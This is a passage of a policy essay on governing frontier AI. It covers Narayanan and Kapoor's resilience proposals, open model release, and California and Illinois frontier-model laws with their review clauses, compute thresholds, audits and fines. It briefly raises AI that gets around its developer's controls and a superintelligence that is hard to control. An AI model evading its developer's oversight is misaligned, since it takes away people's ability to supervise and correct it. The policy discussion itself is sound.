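Narayanan and Kapoor put most of their trust in resilience, which is society's ability to limit harm when something goes wrong. They describe several kinds of resilience policy as "no regret" because these would help however AI develops. Examples include support for a free press, technical expertise in government and early warning systems.

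The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* proposes defenses against hacking and biological weapons. Schools, hospitals and power grid operators could use AI to find weaknesses in their own systems. Governments could reward people who report flaws, screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, and track access to dangerous materials. None of these measures requires deciding whether superintelligence is near, and most also work against attackers who don't use AI.

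They point out that for years computers have been better than people at finding some kinds of software flaws. Attackers could download the tools, but so could defenders, who often had better access to the systems they were protecting. Software became safer without restrictions on the tools, though the transition was painful, and for a while teenagers could bring down major websites. The example is less reassuring about AI that gets around its own developer's controls, because better security at a hospital, for instance, doesn't help the developer supervise its AI.

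One of their policies fails in an intelligence explosion. They favour releasing models openly because this promotes competition and gives more people the means to defend themselves, but they admit that it could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend going ahead cautiously while preparing to change course. But once people have downloaded a dangerous model, a government can stop further releases but can't get that model back, a drawback that cyber defences don't have.

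Governments still neglect resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the number of agencies and legislators who have to cooperate, which they say also makes emergency presidential action look more attractive. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. By that standard, a trigger-based rule is partly extraordinary because it would restrict companies before a catastrophe. But a legislature would have debated the restriction in advance, which is better than leaving one official to invent it in a crisis.

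### When rules should end

People who fear lasting bad rules often favour sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless legislators renew it. If an intelligence explosion never comes, a useless duty will lapse without anyone having to campaign against it. But if the explosion comes late, the law could expire shortly before people need it, and replacing it could take years.

A review clause is safer for reporting duties because the law stays in force while officials reconsider it. Under SB 53's review clause, California's Department of Technology must recommend, by January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, though the legislature can ignore the advice.

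The definition of a frontier model does need regular review. Analysts expect about 30 models above the threshold of 10^26 training operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Many will probably be unremarkable by then. The threshold could also miss capable models, because if training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, developers can match a model at the threshold a year later with about 1.6 × 10^25 operations, less than a sixth as many. An annual review can just about keep up with that pace, but it would be too slow in an intelligence explosion.

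Expiry dates suit emergency powers better. A power to halt a company's research could let officials protect a competitor they favour, so legislators should have to renew it often. Requiring renewal offers limited protection, since Congress repeatedly renewed parts of the Patriot Act. A law could also tie expiry to evidence, for example by ending a duty after five years without any sign of acceleration.

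All three state laws also let companies comply by meeting a federal standard that officials accept as equivalent. Illinois would accept one only if it required outside audits at least as strict as the state's own, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

### Do light duties protect big companies?

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, which passed the Illinois House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, as Schweikert reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026). Sceptics can take the companies' support as a bad sign, because a law that requires what the biggest companies already do costs them very little, while a newcomer has to hire lawyers and auditors. On the day of the House vote, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to match the laws of all three states.

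Lawmakers can answer that newcomers are mostly exempt, because the heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue. A company of that size can afford to write reports. The maximum fine in Illinois, $3 million for a repeat violation, would be only 0.6 percent of its annual revenue. Such a small fine weakens the claim that these laws crush competition, but it also may not deter anyone.

Some costs reach smaller firms anyway. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) predicts that the new documents and audits will change the contracts between AI companies and their business customers. The disadvantage for newcomers would still be much smaller than under a licence, which stops a company from doing business until an official approves. Narayanan and Kapoor reject licensing partly because it concentrates the market.

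Of the duties, auditing is the most likely to favour large companies. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, complained that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the big accounting firms could do the work. Lawmakers clarified who could be an auditor and delayed the start from 2027 to 2028. If there are still too few good auditors by then, the richest companies will probably hire them first.

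Exempting newcomers also carries a risk. A company could raise billions from investors, sell nothing, and use its models only to build better ones. Because it had no revenue, it wouldn't have to send California summaries of its internal risks, even though an intelligence explosion could start at that company as easily as anywhere else. A threshold based on spending on computing power would cover the company and still exempt small firms.
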